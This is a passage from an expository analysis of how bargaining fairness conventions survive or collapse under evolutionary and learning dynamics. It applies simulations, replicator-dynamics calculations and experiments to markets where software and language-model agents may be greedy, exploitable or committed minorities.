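Recovery was slow because pairs of matching obstinate demands, one above half and the other below it, appeared before fairness returned. Responsive agents do well in such a mix, so they came back, and greedy agents followed and caused another collapse. This cycle repeated until a population of fair obstinate agents happened to emerge after one of the collapses. The episode lasted almost 10,000 periods, after which the equal split held to the end of the run. The timing and number of breakdowns differed from run to run, but the switching between the two regimes persisted.

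These results may be partly due to the small population. *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining* (Carpenter, 2002) compared simulated agents with the predictions of the replicator dynamics, a standard learning model, and included a case with sophisticated strategies. According to Dawid and Dermietzel, Carpenter used 1,000 agents and no random changes, and the simulations mostly stayed close to those predictions. A population reached one of Ellingsen's stable states only if it contained a certain minimum share of fair obstinate agents.

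Three strategies are enough to show why such a minimum exists. Greedy agents, who demand everything, earn an average payoff equal to the responsive agents' share of the population. Fair and responsive agents each earn half of their two groups' combined share. Greedy agents therefore earn more whenever responsive agents outnumber fair ones, no matter how many greedy agents there are. Copying won't correct this imbalance, because greedy agents reduce the payoffs of fair and responsive agents equally, so the ratio between those two groups stays the same.

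Luck matters less in a larger population, but the population could still slide. Random changes create responsive and fair agents equally often, but in a mostly fair population nearly all the agents they remove are fair. Responsive agents also earn slightly more than fair ones from the misfits that keep appearing. A rough calculation for a very large population, using Dawid and Dermietzel's 1% rate and copying in proportion to earnings, suggests responsive agents would catch up with fair ones after about 500 rounds of copying, or 25,000 periods at one round every 50 periods.

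These simulations are therefore compatible with Ellingsen's analysis, which shows that a single small disturbance can't dislodge a mostly fair population. In the simulations, disturbances never stop, and the population doesn't stay mostly fair.

### The effect of selection pressure

Selection pressure is how strongly differences in earnings determine whom agents copy. Dawid and Dermietzel varied it by letting each agent look at $k$ randomly chosen agents and copy the one with the highest average earnings. An agent sees the earnings of only a few others when $k$ is 5 and of the whole population when $k$ is 100. They also varied how often agents copied, and whether they all copied at once or each at its own random times.

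Each run's score is how far the average demand lay from half over all 50,000 periods. The score ranges from 0, when everyone always demands half, to 0.5, when everyone always demands everything. The figures below are averages over 20 runs.

| Copying | $k$ = 5 | $k$ = 30 | $k$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, every 50 periods | 0.219 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| All at once, every 5 periods | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
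| At random times, every 50 periods on average | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| At random times, every 5 periods on average | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.041 |

A population would produce a deviation of 0.219 if it demanded the whole pie about 44% of the time and half otherwise. These departures from an even split lowered earnings. When everyone copied at once every 50 periods, agents earned 0.297 on average with $k$ at 5 and 0.46 with $k$ at 100. Every agreement in this game is worth 0.5 per agent, so about 41% of bargains failed with $k$ at 5 and 8% with $k$ at 100.

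Stronger selection reduced the deviation in every comparison but one, where the difference between 0.156 and 0.169 could easily be chance. This is a little surprising, because strong selection made breakdowns more frequent in the run that Dawid and Dermietzel show. If everybody copies the single best earner, a fair population can turn responsive in one step. This can happen when a responsive newcomer meets another newcomer who asks for less than half before the next round of copying. The responsive newcomer may then have the highest average, by a tiny margin, and everyone adopts its strategy. A population of only responsive agents gives in to the first agent who demands everything.

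But strong selection also ends breakdowns quickly. When everyone makes the same demand other than half, almost any successful newcomer can take over, so the population moves from one uniform state to another until it reaches the fair one. A uniform fair population also gives responsive agents less chance to build up slowly. With weak selection, a mixture of fair and responsive agents can persist for a long time, and so can the disorder after a collapse.

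When all agents copy the best earner at once, frequent copying is harmful, because a few lucky encounters can lead the whole population to adopt a bad strategy. The deviation was 0.050 when they copied every 5 periods and 0.033 when they copied every 50. In the other cases, frequent copying gave lower deviations, although the difference was less certain with $k$ at 5 and random timing.

Dawid and Dermietzel interpret a higher $k$ as greater transparency, since people can observe how well more of the others do. A market in which traders can see which software gets the best results would have a high $k$. That would help in their model, where breakdowns are short because greedy agents eliminate the soft agents they exploit. The benefit may not carry over if a company keeps its soft agents in the market whatever they earn, because greedy agents then don't run out of partners.

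### When the exploitable share stays fixed

Suppose a fixed share $e$ of all encounters are with exploitable agents. The other bargainers copy each other and are either fair or greedy. Fair bargainers demand half and always refuse greedy demands. Greedy bargainers demand $x$, so two of them can't agree. Exploitable agents split equally with fair bargainers and give greedy ones what they ask. Let $G$ be the share of encounters in which the partner is greedy.

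A greedy bargainer earns $x$ from exploitable agents and nothing from anyone else, so it averages $ex$ regardless of how many others are greedy. A fair bargainer earns half from everyone who is not greedy, an average of $(1-G)/2$. Greed does better once

$$G > 1 - 2ex.$$

The invasion barrier is the share of greedy agents above which greed earns more than fairness and spreads. Below it, greedy agents earn less than fair ones and disappear. For a demand of 90%, the barrier is 82% when 10% of partners are exploitable and 46% when 30% are. For a greedy demand $x$, it reaches zero when the exploitable share is $e = 1/(2x)$, the ceiling for total refusal.

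Greedy bargainers earn more than fair ones when fair bargainers' share of the population is smaller than $(2x-1)\,e$. For a 90% demand, that means fewer than four fair bargainers for every five exploitable agents. For a demand of everything, it means fewer fair bargainers than exploitable agents, the same condition as in Ellingsen's model. In that model, however, the spread of agents demanding everything shrinks both groups in proportion, whereas here it shrinks only the fair group, so the condition becomes easier to meet as greed spreads.

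In one example, 30% of the population is exploitable, greedy bargainers demand 90%, and the remaining 70% of the population follows the replicator dynamics. If greedy bargainers start at 42% of the population, just below the barrier, they fall to about 8% after ten rounds. If they start at 50%, fair bargainers fall from 20% to about 2% in the same time.

Past the barrier, everyone who copies ends up greedy and earns 0.27, a little over half of what they earned under the convention. Seven encounters in ten end without a deal. A single bargainer who goes back to asking for half has no reason to continue, since only the exploitable agents will agree and the bargainer earns just 0.15. The same is true at any exploitable share $e$ above zero. When all the other copiers are greedy, a greedy bargainer earns $ex$ and a fair one earns $e/2$, and the greedy demand $x$ is more than one half. The exploitable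 agents can therefore keep the convention from returning, even though they are too few to upset it by themselves.

Copying alone can't carry greedy bargainers past the 46% barrier, because they don't earn more until they cross it. But a single software release could overcome the barrier by turning many bargainers greedy on the same day, and so can a temporary rise in the exploitable share. If that share goes from 10% to 60% for a while, it passes the 56% ceiling for a 90% demand, and greed spreads from zero to all the bargainers who copy.

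When the share of soft agents falls back to 10%, the outcome depends on what replaces the others. If their owners switch to whatever earns most just then, the replacements are greedy too. Greedy bargainers then make up 90% of the population, above the barrier of 82%, and the fairness convention does not return. If the replacements demand half and refuse anything less, they far exceed the 8% of the population needed for fair bargaining to earn more than greedy bargaining again, and greedy bargaining dies out.

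As in Skyrms's mix, fair bargainers can return in smaller numbers if they tend to meet each other. Suppose every bargainer who copies has an extra chance $r$ of meeting its own type. A few fair newcomers in a greedy population then earn more than the greedy bargainers if $r/(1-r)$ exceeds $(2x-1)\,e$, where $x$ is the share the greedy demand and $e$ is the fraction of partners who are exploitable. With a 90% demand, $r$ has to be above 7% if a tenth of partners are exploitable, and above 19% if 30% are.

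### Greed that limits itself and greed that feeds on itself

Total refusal is the extreme case. Let fair bargainers now accept a demand of $x$ with probability $p$ and keep everything else the same. A greedy bargainer gets an average of $px$ from each fair partner, who gets $p(1-x)$. The advantage of greed over fairness is

$$A = \underbrace{ex + (1-e-G)\,px}_{\text{greedy bargainer}} - \underbrace{\left[\tfrac12(1-G) + G\,p(1-x)\right]}_{\text{fair bargainer}}.$$

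Collecting the terms that contain $G$ gives

$$A = \left[ex + (1-e)\,px - \tfrac12\right] + G\left(\tfrac12 - p\right).$$

The term in square brackets is the first greedy bargainer's advantage in a fair population. The slope condition requires that this advantage not be positive. The last term shows that the advantage changes at a rate of $\tfrac12 - p$ as greed spreads, regardless of the size of the demand or the exploitable share.

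When a greedy partner replaces a fair one, a greedy bargainer loses the $px$ it would have got from the fair partner. A fair bargainer loses half the pie but gains $p(1-x)$ by sometimes giving in. The fair bargainer therefore loses more than the greedy one when $p$ is below one half, and less when $p$ is above it.

When fair bargainers accept greedy demands more than half the time, greed therefore spreads only up to a point. Greedy bargainers depend on fair partners who often give in, and each new greedy bargainer leaves fewer of them. Suppose fair bargainers accept a 60% demand four times in five and 30% of partners are exploitable. The first greedy bargainer earns 0.516 on average instead of 0.5, so others copy the strategy until about 5% of the population is greedy. If half of partners are exploitable, greed stops spreading at about 13%. The equal split remains the most common demand,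 but a minority always ask for more.

When fair bargainers accept greedy demands less than half the time, greedy bargainers do better relative to fair ones as they become more common. Greed dies out unless it is common enough to pass a barrier, beyond which it spreads to everyone who copies. The table gives this barrier for two demands when fair bargainers always refuse them, and for the larger demand when they accept it one time in five.

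| Exploitable share $e$ | 60% demand, always refused | 90% demand, always refused | 90% demand, accepted one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| 20% | 76% | 64% | 59% |
| 30% | 64% | 46% | 35% |
| 40% | 52% | 28% | 11% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | No barrier |

When few agents are exploitable, it hardly matters whether fair bargainers occasionally accept greedy demands. If 10% of agents are exploitable, accepting occasionally slightly raises the barrier that protects the fairness convention, because fair bargainers recover more from greedy partners than they give away. As exploitable agents become more common, occasional acceptance lowers the barrier a great deal.

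In the $10 experiment described earlier, people accepted offers of $4 more than half the time and offers of $3 less than half the time. If they responded to other bargainers' demands the same way, demands for $6 could become profitable at a low exploitable share, but would then level off. Demands for $7 would need a much larger exploitable share or a sudden influx of greedy bargainers to take hold, and copying would not stop them afterwards. So a market where a few people ask for 60% is not necessarily heading for collapse, while a market with no greedy demands may be close to the point where large ones take over.

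A refusal rule can change which of these cases applies. The gentlest rule that deters greed when nobody is exploitable accepts a demand of $x$ with probability $1/(2x)$, which is never below one half. A steeper rule, with a slope of 1, accepts with probability $(1-x)/x$, which falls below one half for demands above two thirds. The steeper rule is much better at keeping the first greedy bargainers from profiting. But if many arrive together, fair bargainers who follow it lose more deals, and greed can then sustain itself for demands above two thirds.

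The analysis so far assumes that $p$ stays constant as greedy demands spread. But refusing costs money, so copying may also favour fair bargainers who refuse less often. In that case, $p$ would rise as greedy demands became common.

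## What happens when bargainers learn from past deals

Copying the best earner requires knowing what other people earn. A bicycle seller more often knows only what others have asked for or paid, but he can work out which price would have earned the most from recent buyers and ask for that. Peyton Young modelled this kind of learning in 1993.

### Young's model

The model has two groups, such as buyers and sellers, who play the demand game over and over. Every round has the same steps:

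1. Chance picks one buyer and one seller.
2. Each looks at a random sample of the other group's recent demands.
3. Each makes the demand that would have earned the most on average against that sample.
4. Now and then, one of them makes a random demand instead, by mistake or as an experiment.
5. Both demands enter the record, and the oldest pair drops out.

Nobody in the model tries to influence what others will expect. Young (2015) defends this assumption in *The Evolution of Social Norms* as a plausible baseline for large groups, where one person rarely has much effect.

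*Memory retrieval in the demand game with a few possible splits* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario, 2024) studies a version of the game with only three demands, taken here to be 40%, 50% and 60%. With these demands, the thresholds given earlier for outsiders facing a mixed group become tipping points for what bargainers learn.

A bargainer raises a demand from half to 60% only if more than five sixths of sampled partners asked for 40% and the rest asked for half. The same bargainer drops to 40% once more than a fifth of them asked for 60%, because asking for half then succeeds less than four times in five and earns less than 40% of the pie on average. Lowering a demand takes much less evidence than raising it, because asking for 60% risks losing half the pie to gain a tenth of it, while asking for 40% gives up a tenth to avoid losing half.

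The table gives both tipping points for larger demands as well. Soft partners ask for exactly what the greedy demand leaves.

| Greedy demand | Learners become greedy if soft partners exceed | Learners give way if greedy partners exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 20% |
| 70% | 71% | 40% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 56% | 80% |

For demands above about 81%, soft partners change a learner's behaviour more easily than greedy ones do.

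### Which convention lasts longest

Without mistakes, each of the three exact splits would last forever once every deal in the record used it. Mistakes move the population between them, and some splits are easier to leave than others.

Suppose everyone samples 30 past demands. When the custom is an equal split, a buyer has no reason to accept 40% until 6 of the 30 sampled sellers have asked for 60%. When the custom is 60% for sellers and 40% for buyers, a seller starts to consider asking for half once 5 of the 30 sampled buyers have asked for half, because a 60% demand then succeeds 25 times in 30 and yields 50% on average. Leaving the equal split therefore takes six mistakes and leaving the unfair one takes five, a difference that matters more when mistakes are rarer.

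A convention is stochastically stable if, over a very long run, the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as the mistake rate shrinks towards zero. In this example, only the equal split qualifies. Young found that when there are many possible demands, the long-run convention is the Nash bargaining solution. This split maximises the product of the two sides' utilities, with more weight on the side that takes larger samples. If both sides have the same attitude to risk and take equally large samples, each gets half. *Evolutionary Dynamics of the Nash Demand Game* (2011) used a different evolutionary model and also found that random changes of strategy lead to a fair split.

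A population can take too long to reach its long-run outcome for that outcome to matter in practice. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated a single population whose members could demand 30%, 50% or 70% and remembered their own recent partners. From one starting point, 100 agents settled on the equal split within 80 periods. From another, they fell into a fractious state that lasted more than a billion periods, demanding either 70% or 30% and averaging about a quarter of the pie. Even with ten agents, who remembered 13 partners and chose at random one time in ten, leaving this state took over 100,000 periods on average. The wait grew exponentially with both memory length and population size.

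Real customs can also outlast the conditions that might have justified them. Young describes a survey of several thousand Illinois farms on which landowners and tenants split the harvest. Over 98% of share contracts used one of three splits: half each, 40:60, or one third to two thirds. In one northern county, almost all gave each side half, even though the best land was nearly twice as productive as the worst. Young argues that soil and wages alone would be unlikely to produce such round numbers.

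### When one side knows more

The number of available splits matters if one side samples more of the record of past deals than the other. Bilancini and colleagues show that with three possible demands, the equal split becomes the convention in the long run if the unequal splits are extreme enough. A milder unequal split that favors the better-informed side can replace it.

If neither side minds risk, the formulas imply that an unequal split giving one side a share $g$ of the pie replaces the equal split once that side samples more than $2g$ times as many past demands as the other. For a 60:40 split, the threshold is 1.2 times as many, so if buyers sample 30 demands, sellers have to sample more than 36 to get the larger share. For a 70:30 split, it is 1.4 times as many. Splits more lopsided than about 71:29 never replace the equal split, however many more demands one side samples.

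Extreme splits are fragile because the side with the smaller share risks little by asking for more. A buyer who normally gets 20% does better by asking for 80% once a quarter of sampled sellers have asked for only 20%. Restricting a market to mild inequalities may therefore make an unfair custom more likely to last. When Bilancini and colleagues added more possible splits and allowed only small mistakes, the result again depended on how unequal the mildest unfair split was.

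Software could create such differences, since an agent with access to a price database can sample thousands of deals while a person remembers only a few. But a large sample doesn't protect an agent whose partners know how it learns. Young describes an experiment by Gallo in which six people played buyers and divided 17 tokens with a programmed seller for 50 rounds. The seller sampled eight of the buyers' recent demands, made the best reply 95% of the time and otherwise chose at random. The buyers knew that it was responding to their past demands.

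In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers ended up asking for the same amount, which was always more than half and ranged from 9 to 14 tokens. The seller's program didn't include a fair share to hold out for, so buyers could lower the share it expected by repeatedly asking for more.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, studied bargainers who anticipate the other side's response. A clever seller looks at what sellers have been asking for, predicts how a buyer would respond to those demands, and makes the best demand against that response. In the game with 40%, 50% and 60% demands, a clever seller who sees more than a fifth of sellers ask for 60% expects buyers to ask for 40%, and so asks for 60% too. An ordinary seller asks for 60% only after seeing more than five sixths of buyers ask for 40%.

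Sáez-Martí and Weibull found that bargainers sometimes benefit from this kind of cleverness. If everyone is equally well informed about past play, however, the Nash bargaining solution is still the only long-run outcome. In the three-demand example, clever sellers can speed up a shift once it has begun, but it still begins only when mistaken greedy demands make up at least a fifth of someone's sample.

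### How soft partners keep greed going

Suppose everyone samples 11 past demands, a number that avoids ties. A buyer will then settle for 40% after seeing at least three demands for 60%, and a seller will ask for 60% after seeing at least ten demands for 40%. If 10% of sellers ask for 60% and the rest ask for half, about 9% of buyers will see enough demands for 60% to settle for 40%. If instead 10% of buyers ask for 40% and the rest ask for half, only about one seller in a billion will see enough demands for 40% to ask for 60%.

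A single buyer who always asks for 40% would eventually shift the convention, because at some point that buyer would happen to be selected often enough to fill the sellers' samples. In a large market, this would take an extremely long time.

Greedy sellers can change the convention much sooner. Suppose a fixed share of sellers always ask for 60%, perhaps because their software does, while everyone else in a very large market keeps learning from fresh samples of 11 past deals. The convention changes if that share is above a threshold just under 25%. At 20%, about 38% of buyers ask for only 40%, but hardly any other sellers see enough of these buyers to raise their own demands. At 25%, more than half of buyers ask for only 40% at first. A few more sellers then ask for 60%, which leads more buyers to ask for 40%, until almost everyone splits 60:40.

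Soft buyers lower this tipping point only a little. If a fifth of buyers always ask for 40%, greedy sellers still need to make up about 21% of sellers. Soft buyers matter more because they make greedy demands profitable. In a market with only fair buyers, a seller who asks for 60% earns nothing and has good reason to stop. If sellers can search for another buyer, and each delay shrinks the pie by 5%, asking for 60% becomes worthwhile once more than 20% of buyers are soft.

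Searching also puts more greedy demands in the record. If a quarter of buyers are soft and all others refuse, a seller who insists on 60% needs four attempts on average to make a sale. Each greedy sale adds an average of four demands for 60% to the record, while each fair sale adds one demand for half. If all sellers make the same number of sales, greedy demands make up a quarter of the record when just one seller in 13 is greedy. Buyers who learn from these demands then start giving way to all sellers, including the fair ones.

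Soft partners thus help greedy sellers in the same way that a good fallback helps the powerful members in LaCroix and O'Connor's model.

### How software deals enter the record

Young's bargainers see every demand, including those that failed, but price data usually cover only completed sales. Suppose half of all bicycle sellers ask $60 and half ask $76, and one buyer in ten accepts the higher price. Only about 9% of recorded sales are at $76, although half of the demands were. Buyers who rely on recorded prices therefore underestimate how common high demands are, and are slower to give way.

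Sellers are misled in the opposite direction. They see that some buyers paid $76 but not that nine in ten retaliated by refusing. A seller who asked for the average recorded price would ask for $61.45. If other sellers did the same and buyers took the new average as the fair price, the customary price would gradually rise even though most buyers had refused to pay more than $60.

The record also hides software that asks for half but accepts less. Sales at $76 may be the first evidence that such software is in the market.

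One widely used model can account for a large part of this record. In Anthropic's employee market, Claude models made all 186 deals, so anyone guided by those prices would have been learning from one company's software. In an open market, an agent used by only 5% of buyers would represent the buyer in about a third of recorded deals if it made ten times as many deals per person as other buyers do. A sample of 11 of its deals mostly shows how one product behaves, though it may look like evidence about 11 buyers.

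A shared model also undermines the argument for stochastic stability, which assumes that upsetting a convention takes many separate mistakes close together. With samples of 30, six sellers have to make greedy demands before any buyer considers giving way. If each seller independently makes a random demand 1% of the time, the chance that six particular demands are all random is one in a trillion. But if a fifth of sellers use the same software, a single faulty update can make all of their demands greedy on the same day, which may easily upset the equal split.

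### Experiments with committed minorities

Several experiments have measured how large a minority must be to change a convention, though they used naming tasks instead of bargaining. Young describes the basic design, which comes from a study by Centola and Baronchelli. Groups of 24 to 96 people played 25 rounds. In each round, people met in pairs and each proposed a name for a pictured face without communicating. They earned a reward if the names matched and paid a small penalty otherwise. One name displaced the others when anyone could meet anyone, but different names took hold in different places when people met only their nearest neighbours on a ring.

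In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) let ten groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name, then added a committed minority of people working for the experimenters, who kept using a new name whatever their partners did. The rest of the group switched to the new name when the minority made up about 25% of the group or more, but smaller minorities failed to change the convention.

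A committed quarter of the population can be enough to spread a new name, even if people switch only when most of their recent partners use it. With samples of 11, some people will see a majority using the new name by chance. They switch, which makes such majorities more common. The same calculation as for the greedy sellers puts the tipping point at about a quarter.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the naming game with language models. Agents met in pairs, and each chose a name from a fixed list after seeing a short history of its own recent encounters. Populations settled on shared names without central instruction, and committed minorities could overturn them. The share of committed agents needed ranged from a few percent of the population to more than half, depending on the model and the competing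 names, so a threshold measured with one model doesn't reliably predict the threshold for another.

These thresholds don't apply directly to bargaining. People coordinate as well as before once everybody uses a new name, but a buyer who moves from half to 40% loses a fifth of their income from every deal. Buyers therefore need more evidence before they accept a larger demand. With samples of 11, greedy sellers need to make up just under 25% of sellers to establish a 60:40 split, but about 36% to establish a 70:30 split. The first figure is similar to the one from the naming experiment only by coincidence.

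The committed people in these experiments also insisted on the new name, so their closest counterparts in bargaining are greedy agents that keep asking for more after every refusal, rather than exploitable agents, which yield. A 10% share of exploitable agents in a market is therefore not equivalent to a 10% committed minority. To estimate the danger, we also need to know how many greedy agents the exploitable ones can support and how often the greedy agents make demands.

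Experiments have also begun to separate what language models do from what they expect. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) placed 12 agents in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent received 10 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. An agent got back only 0.4 of each token it contributed, so it did best by keeping its tokens and letting the others contribute.

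The agents privately reported what they thought others typically contributed and what was socially acceptable. Asking for these reports and showing them to the agents in later rounds raised contributions in all four model families, by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens. Agents also came to agree more over time, though less about what was acceptable than about what was typical. When their contributions differed from either expectation, they tended to move towards it in the next round, slightly more strongly towards what they thought acceptable.

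Muralidharan and colleagues then disrupted the groups with adversarial behaviour. The agents' expectations recovered faster than their contributions. Bargaining agents that reacted similarly could still describe half as the fair share while accepting less, so asking them what is fair would not reveal whether the convention had recovered. The result may not carry over to larger models or to bargaining. The models tested were small by 2026 standards, including GPT-4o-mini and three with seven or eight billion parameters, and contributing to a common pot is different from refusing a greedy demand.

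## Whether agents that refuse unfair offers survive

An agent that refuses an unfair offer loses what it was offered, while everyone benefits from the deterrence. The introduction to *Evolution of egalitarian social norm by resource management* describes how this can make the norm collapse, because anyone who cares only about income should leave the enforcing to others.

### The price of a refusal

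Suppose proposers demand a greedy share $x$ in a fraction $G$ of encounters and offer half in the rest. An exploitable responder gets $1-x$ from every greedy proposer. A retaliator accepts the greedy demand with probability $p$ and so averages $p(1-x)$. Both get half from fair proposers, which means that over all encounters the retaliator earns less by

$$G\,(1-p)\,(1-x).$$

If one seller in ten asks for 90% of the gain, retaliators, who always refuse such offers, average 0.45 of the gain, and exploitable buyers, who accept them, average 0.46. Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio of exploitable buyers to retaliators then doubles in about 32 rounds. Doubling takes about 340 rounds if only one seller in a hundred asks for 90%, and about 35,000 if only one in ten thousand does.

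How much a retaliator loses also depends on its refusal rule. A retaliator that always refuses unfair demands loses 40% of the pie when someone demands 60%, and 10% when someone demands 90%. The most lenient rule that deters greed when nobody is exploitable accepts a demand for a share $x$ with probability $1/(2x)$, which reduces the average loss to 6.7% and 4.4% of the pie, respectively. Lenient rules therefore help retaliators survive, especially against smaller demands.

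When no one makes greedy demands, selection neither reduces nor maintains the number of retaliators. Their numbers can then fall by chance, as they did before the breakdowns in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations. As a rough rule from population genetics, chance outweighs selection when the relative difference in earnings is smaller than one divided by the population size. If one seller in a hundred demands 90%, that difference is 0.2%, so chance dominates in populations much smaller than 500.

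Greedy proposers can weaken the convention even if they die out, as in Ellingsen's game, and the damage from repeated attempts accumulates. Suppose they demand 75%, retaliators always refuse, and proposers and responders copy only within their own groups. Greedy proposers then earn more than fair ones once the exploitable share of responders, $y$, exceeds two thirds. If $G$ is the greedy share of proposers, $y^2(1-y)/(1-G)$ stays constant in the continuous-time replicator dynamics, so we can calculate $y$ at the end of each wave of greedy proposals.

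If half of responders are exploitable and 10% of proposers suddenly turn greedy, the greedy proposers disappear, but by then the exploitable share of responders has risen to about 57%. A second wave of the same size then breaks the fairness convention. If only 10% of responders are exploitable at the start, the first wave raises that share by less than one percentage point, and it takes 27 waves to break the convention. The share of responders who refuse unfair offers can recover between waves only if some other process restores it.

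### Noise that replaces lost retaliators

One possible reason agents that refuse unfair offers survive is error. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, modelled proposers and responders who divide a pie of 40 and evolve separately in two very large groups. Each proposer has a fixed offer from 1 to 40, and each responder has a fixed minimum. More successful strategies spread, but a small fraction of each group keeps misreading the game and adopts a strategy at random. The result depended on which group made more of these errors.

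| Responders' noise compared with proposers' | Usual offer out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as high or more | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
| A tenth | 2 or 3 |
| A hundredth or less | 1 |

An offer of 9, a little over 20% of the pie, lasted because refusing a lower offer, such as 4, costs a responder money only when somebody makes one. If few proposers do, selection against refusing is weak, and random errors among responders replace the refusers it removes. Errors among proposers strengthen that selection, because responders who refuse an unusually low offer lose money. When proposers offered 9, almost no responders refused. Many would have accepted less, but enough would have refused to make a lower offer unprofitable.

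Gale and colleagues had reason to expect more noise among responders, because people pay less attention when less is at stake, and a responder choosing between a tiny share and nothing has little to lose. When they let the noise in each group fall as the stakes rose, responders were 2 to 3.5 times as noisy as proposers, and the usual offer was 9 in all 16 versions they tried.

This doesn't preserve an equal split, however. In one set of runs, Gale and colleagues varied the starting point. When the population began with a complete fair convention, in which all proposers offered 20 and all responders insisted on 20, offers still fell to 10, a quarter of the pie. When all responders started out willing to accept 5, offers settled at 5, so noise could preserve some willingness to refuse low offers but didn't create it.

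Having up to 95% of the players who misread the game fall back on an even split also made almost no difference. Selection quickly removes responders who insist on 20 when nearly everyone offers 9, because they lose almost every deal. Responders who insist on 8 or 9 lose almost nothing.

Gale and colleagues warn against reading much into the figure of 20%. Offers are lower when errors more often produce very low minimums, and higher when errors produce somewhat higher ones. Their main claim is that offers can stay far above the minimum even when noise is tiny, provided that responders are noisy enough relative to proposers. Early stability is not much of a guide, because offers quickly reached 7 or 9 and appeared to settle in every version of the model with fixed noise, but later fell to 1 in some of them. Over a much longer run, they expect random shocks to bring about the selfish outcome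 anyway.

A version with only two offers shows exactly how much noise is enough. The pie is 4, and proposers either offer 2, which everyone accepts, or keep 3 and offer 1. Write $\delta_P$ and $\delta_R$ for the noise among proposers and responders. Random choices are equally likely to be greedy or fair, and to be yielding or firm. Near the fair convention, the greedy share $G$ and the exploitable share $y$ stop changing when selection balances noise in both groups:

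$$G\,(2-3y)=\tfrac12\,\delta_P \qquad\text{and}\qquad G\,y(1-y)=\delta_R\left(y-\tfrac12\right).$$

In the first equation, selection removes greedy proposers as fast as errors produce them. In the second, greedy offers favour responders who yield, while errors pull the responders back towards an even mix. Eliminating $G$ gives

$$\frac{\delta_R}{\delta_P}=\frac{y(1-y)}{(2-3y)(2y-1)}.$$

For values of $y$ between one half and two thirds, the right-hand side is at least $3+2\sqrt2$, or about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, no balance is possible and offers fall to 1. If responders are ten times as noisy, the exploitable share settles at about 53%, below the two thirds at which greedy offers become profitable.

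The balance depends on errors that produce refusal half the time. If more than five ninths of newcomers instead accept unfair offers, for whatever reason, the population will eventually contain enough of them that demanding 90% earns more than an even split, even if everyone else refuses. This can happen before anyone has made a greedy demand.

### Weak selection and its critics

Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, tested whether fairness could evolve without assuming that responders are noisier than proposers. They simulated 100 agents, each with an amount it would offer and a minimum it would accept. Every agent played every other as both proposer and responder. Agents then copied others, with a preference for high earners, and occasionally adopted a random strategy. When this preference was weak enough, average offers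 lay between 30% and 50% and average minimums between 25% and 40%, close to what people do in experiments.

Agents that refuse unfair offers can survive partly because a refusal can hurt the proposer more than the responder. Suppose one agent offers 30% and refuses anything less, while another does the same at 20%. When the first proposes, the second accepts, so the first gets 70% and the second gets 30%. When the second proposes, the first refuses and both get nothing. The fairer agent comes out ahead, which matters when the two are competing to replace each other in a small population. But its lead shrinks as its offer rises, and disappears at half. When random strategies are rare and selection is very weak, the most common strategy is to offer a third and refuse anything less.

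More frequent random strategies widen the gap between the most common offer and the most common minimum, because a proposer facing a wide mix of responders needs to offer more, while a responder still loses by refusing. If one copy in 20 is random, the offer rises to about 43% and the minimum falls to about 14%.

Rand and colleagues also asked 140 people online to play a single ultimatum game for 40 cents. People who were less sure who around them was successful offered more and demanded more. Those who thought first impressions were unreliable offered more but didn't demand more. The study used these two survey answers as stand-ins for weak selection and frequent random change, respectively. Both patterns fit the model, but they are correlations and could have other causes. Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015), in *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*,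 found that weak selection also favours fairness when proposers and responders evolve separately on a grid. Under strong selection, interacting only with neighbours helped fairness.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that both models get their results mainly from how they introduce new strategies. Each newcomer's minimum acceptable offer is drawn at random between nothing and the whole pie, so it averages half the pie. If selection has pushed minimums close to zero, almost every newcomer has a higher one, so newcomers raise the average whether or not refusing has any advantage. If earnings had no effect on which strategies spread, the average minimum would be half the pie because that is the middle of the range.

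Akdeniz and van Veelen reran both models but let strategies change only in small steps instead. In their version of the simulations by Rand and colleagues, each new offer or minimum was within 0.1 of the old one, and average offers and minimums dropped considerably. They could still reproduce laboratory averages by weakening selection further, but other predictions then failed. Members of one population became nearly identical while the population as a whole wandered over the entire range, and average offers were almost unrelated to average minimums. In real experiments, people within one society differ a lot, societies differ less, and offers are related to what responders will accept.

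Rand and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They reported that small changes gave qualitatively similar results, and that both the most common strategy and the average strategy were fair when selection was not too strong.

A second test uses the distribution of people's minimum acceptable offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that if refusing only ever costs money, lower minimums should always be more common than higher ones, with zero the most common. They pooled eight experiments in which people stated in advance what they would accept, and found that fewer people chose minimums below 25% of the pie than between 25% and 50%. In another set of experiments, people rejected very low offers more often than they accepted them, whereas selfish people who sometimes make mistakes would accept any positive offer more often than not.

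This is strong evidence against error as the main reason people refuse. It may not refute every version of the model by Rand and colleagues, who describe runs in which the most common minimum was above zero. Either way, the practical conclusion for a fair convention is the same, because neither model reliably keeps minimums near one half.

### Being known to refuse

Akdeniz and van Veelen think a better explanation must give refusers some benefit. They build on the idea behind Nowak and colleagues' model, in which proposers learn what responders have accepted. In their model, a proposer sees the minimum offer the responder will accept with a fixed probability. Every agent has three traits: the offer it makes when it can't see the responder's minimum, the highest minimum it will match when it sees one, and its own minimum as a responder. All three evolve through small changes.

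When proposers never saw the minimum offer each responder would take, responders accepted low offers. As proposers became more likely to see these minimums, responders raised them. Proposers who couldn't see the minimums then had to offer more too, because they met more responders who refused low offers. Economists call this commitment, because a responder loses money with each refusal but gets better offers by being known to refuse.

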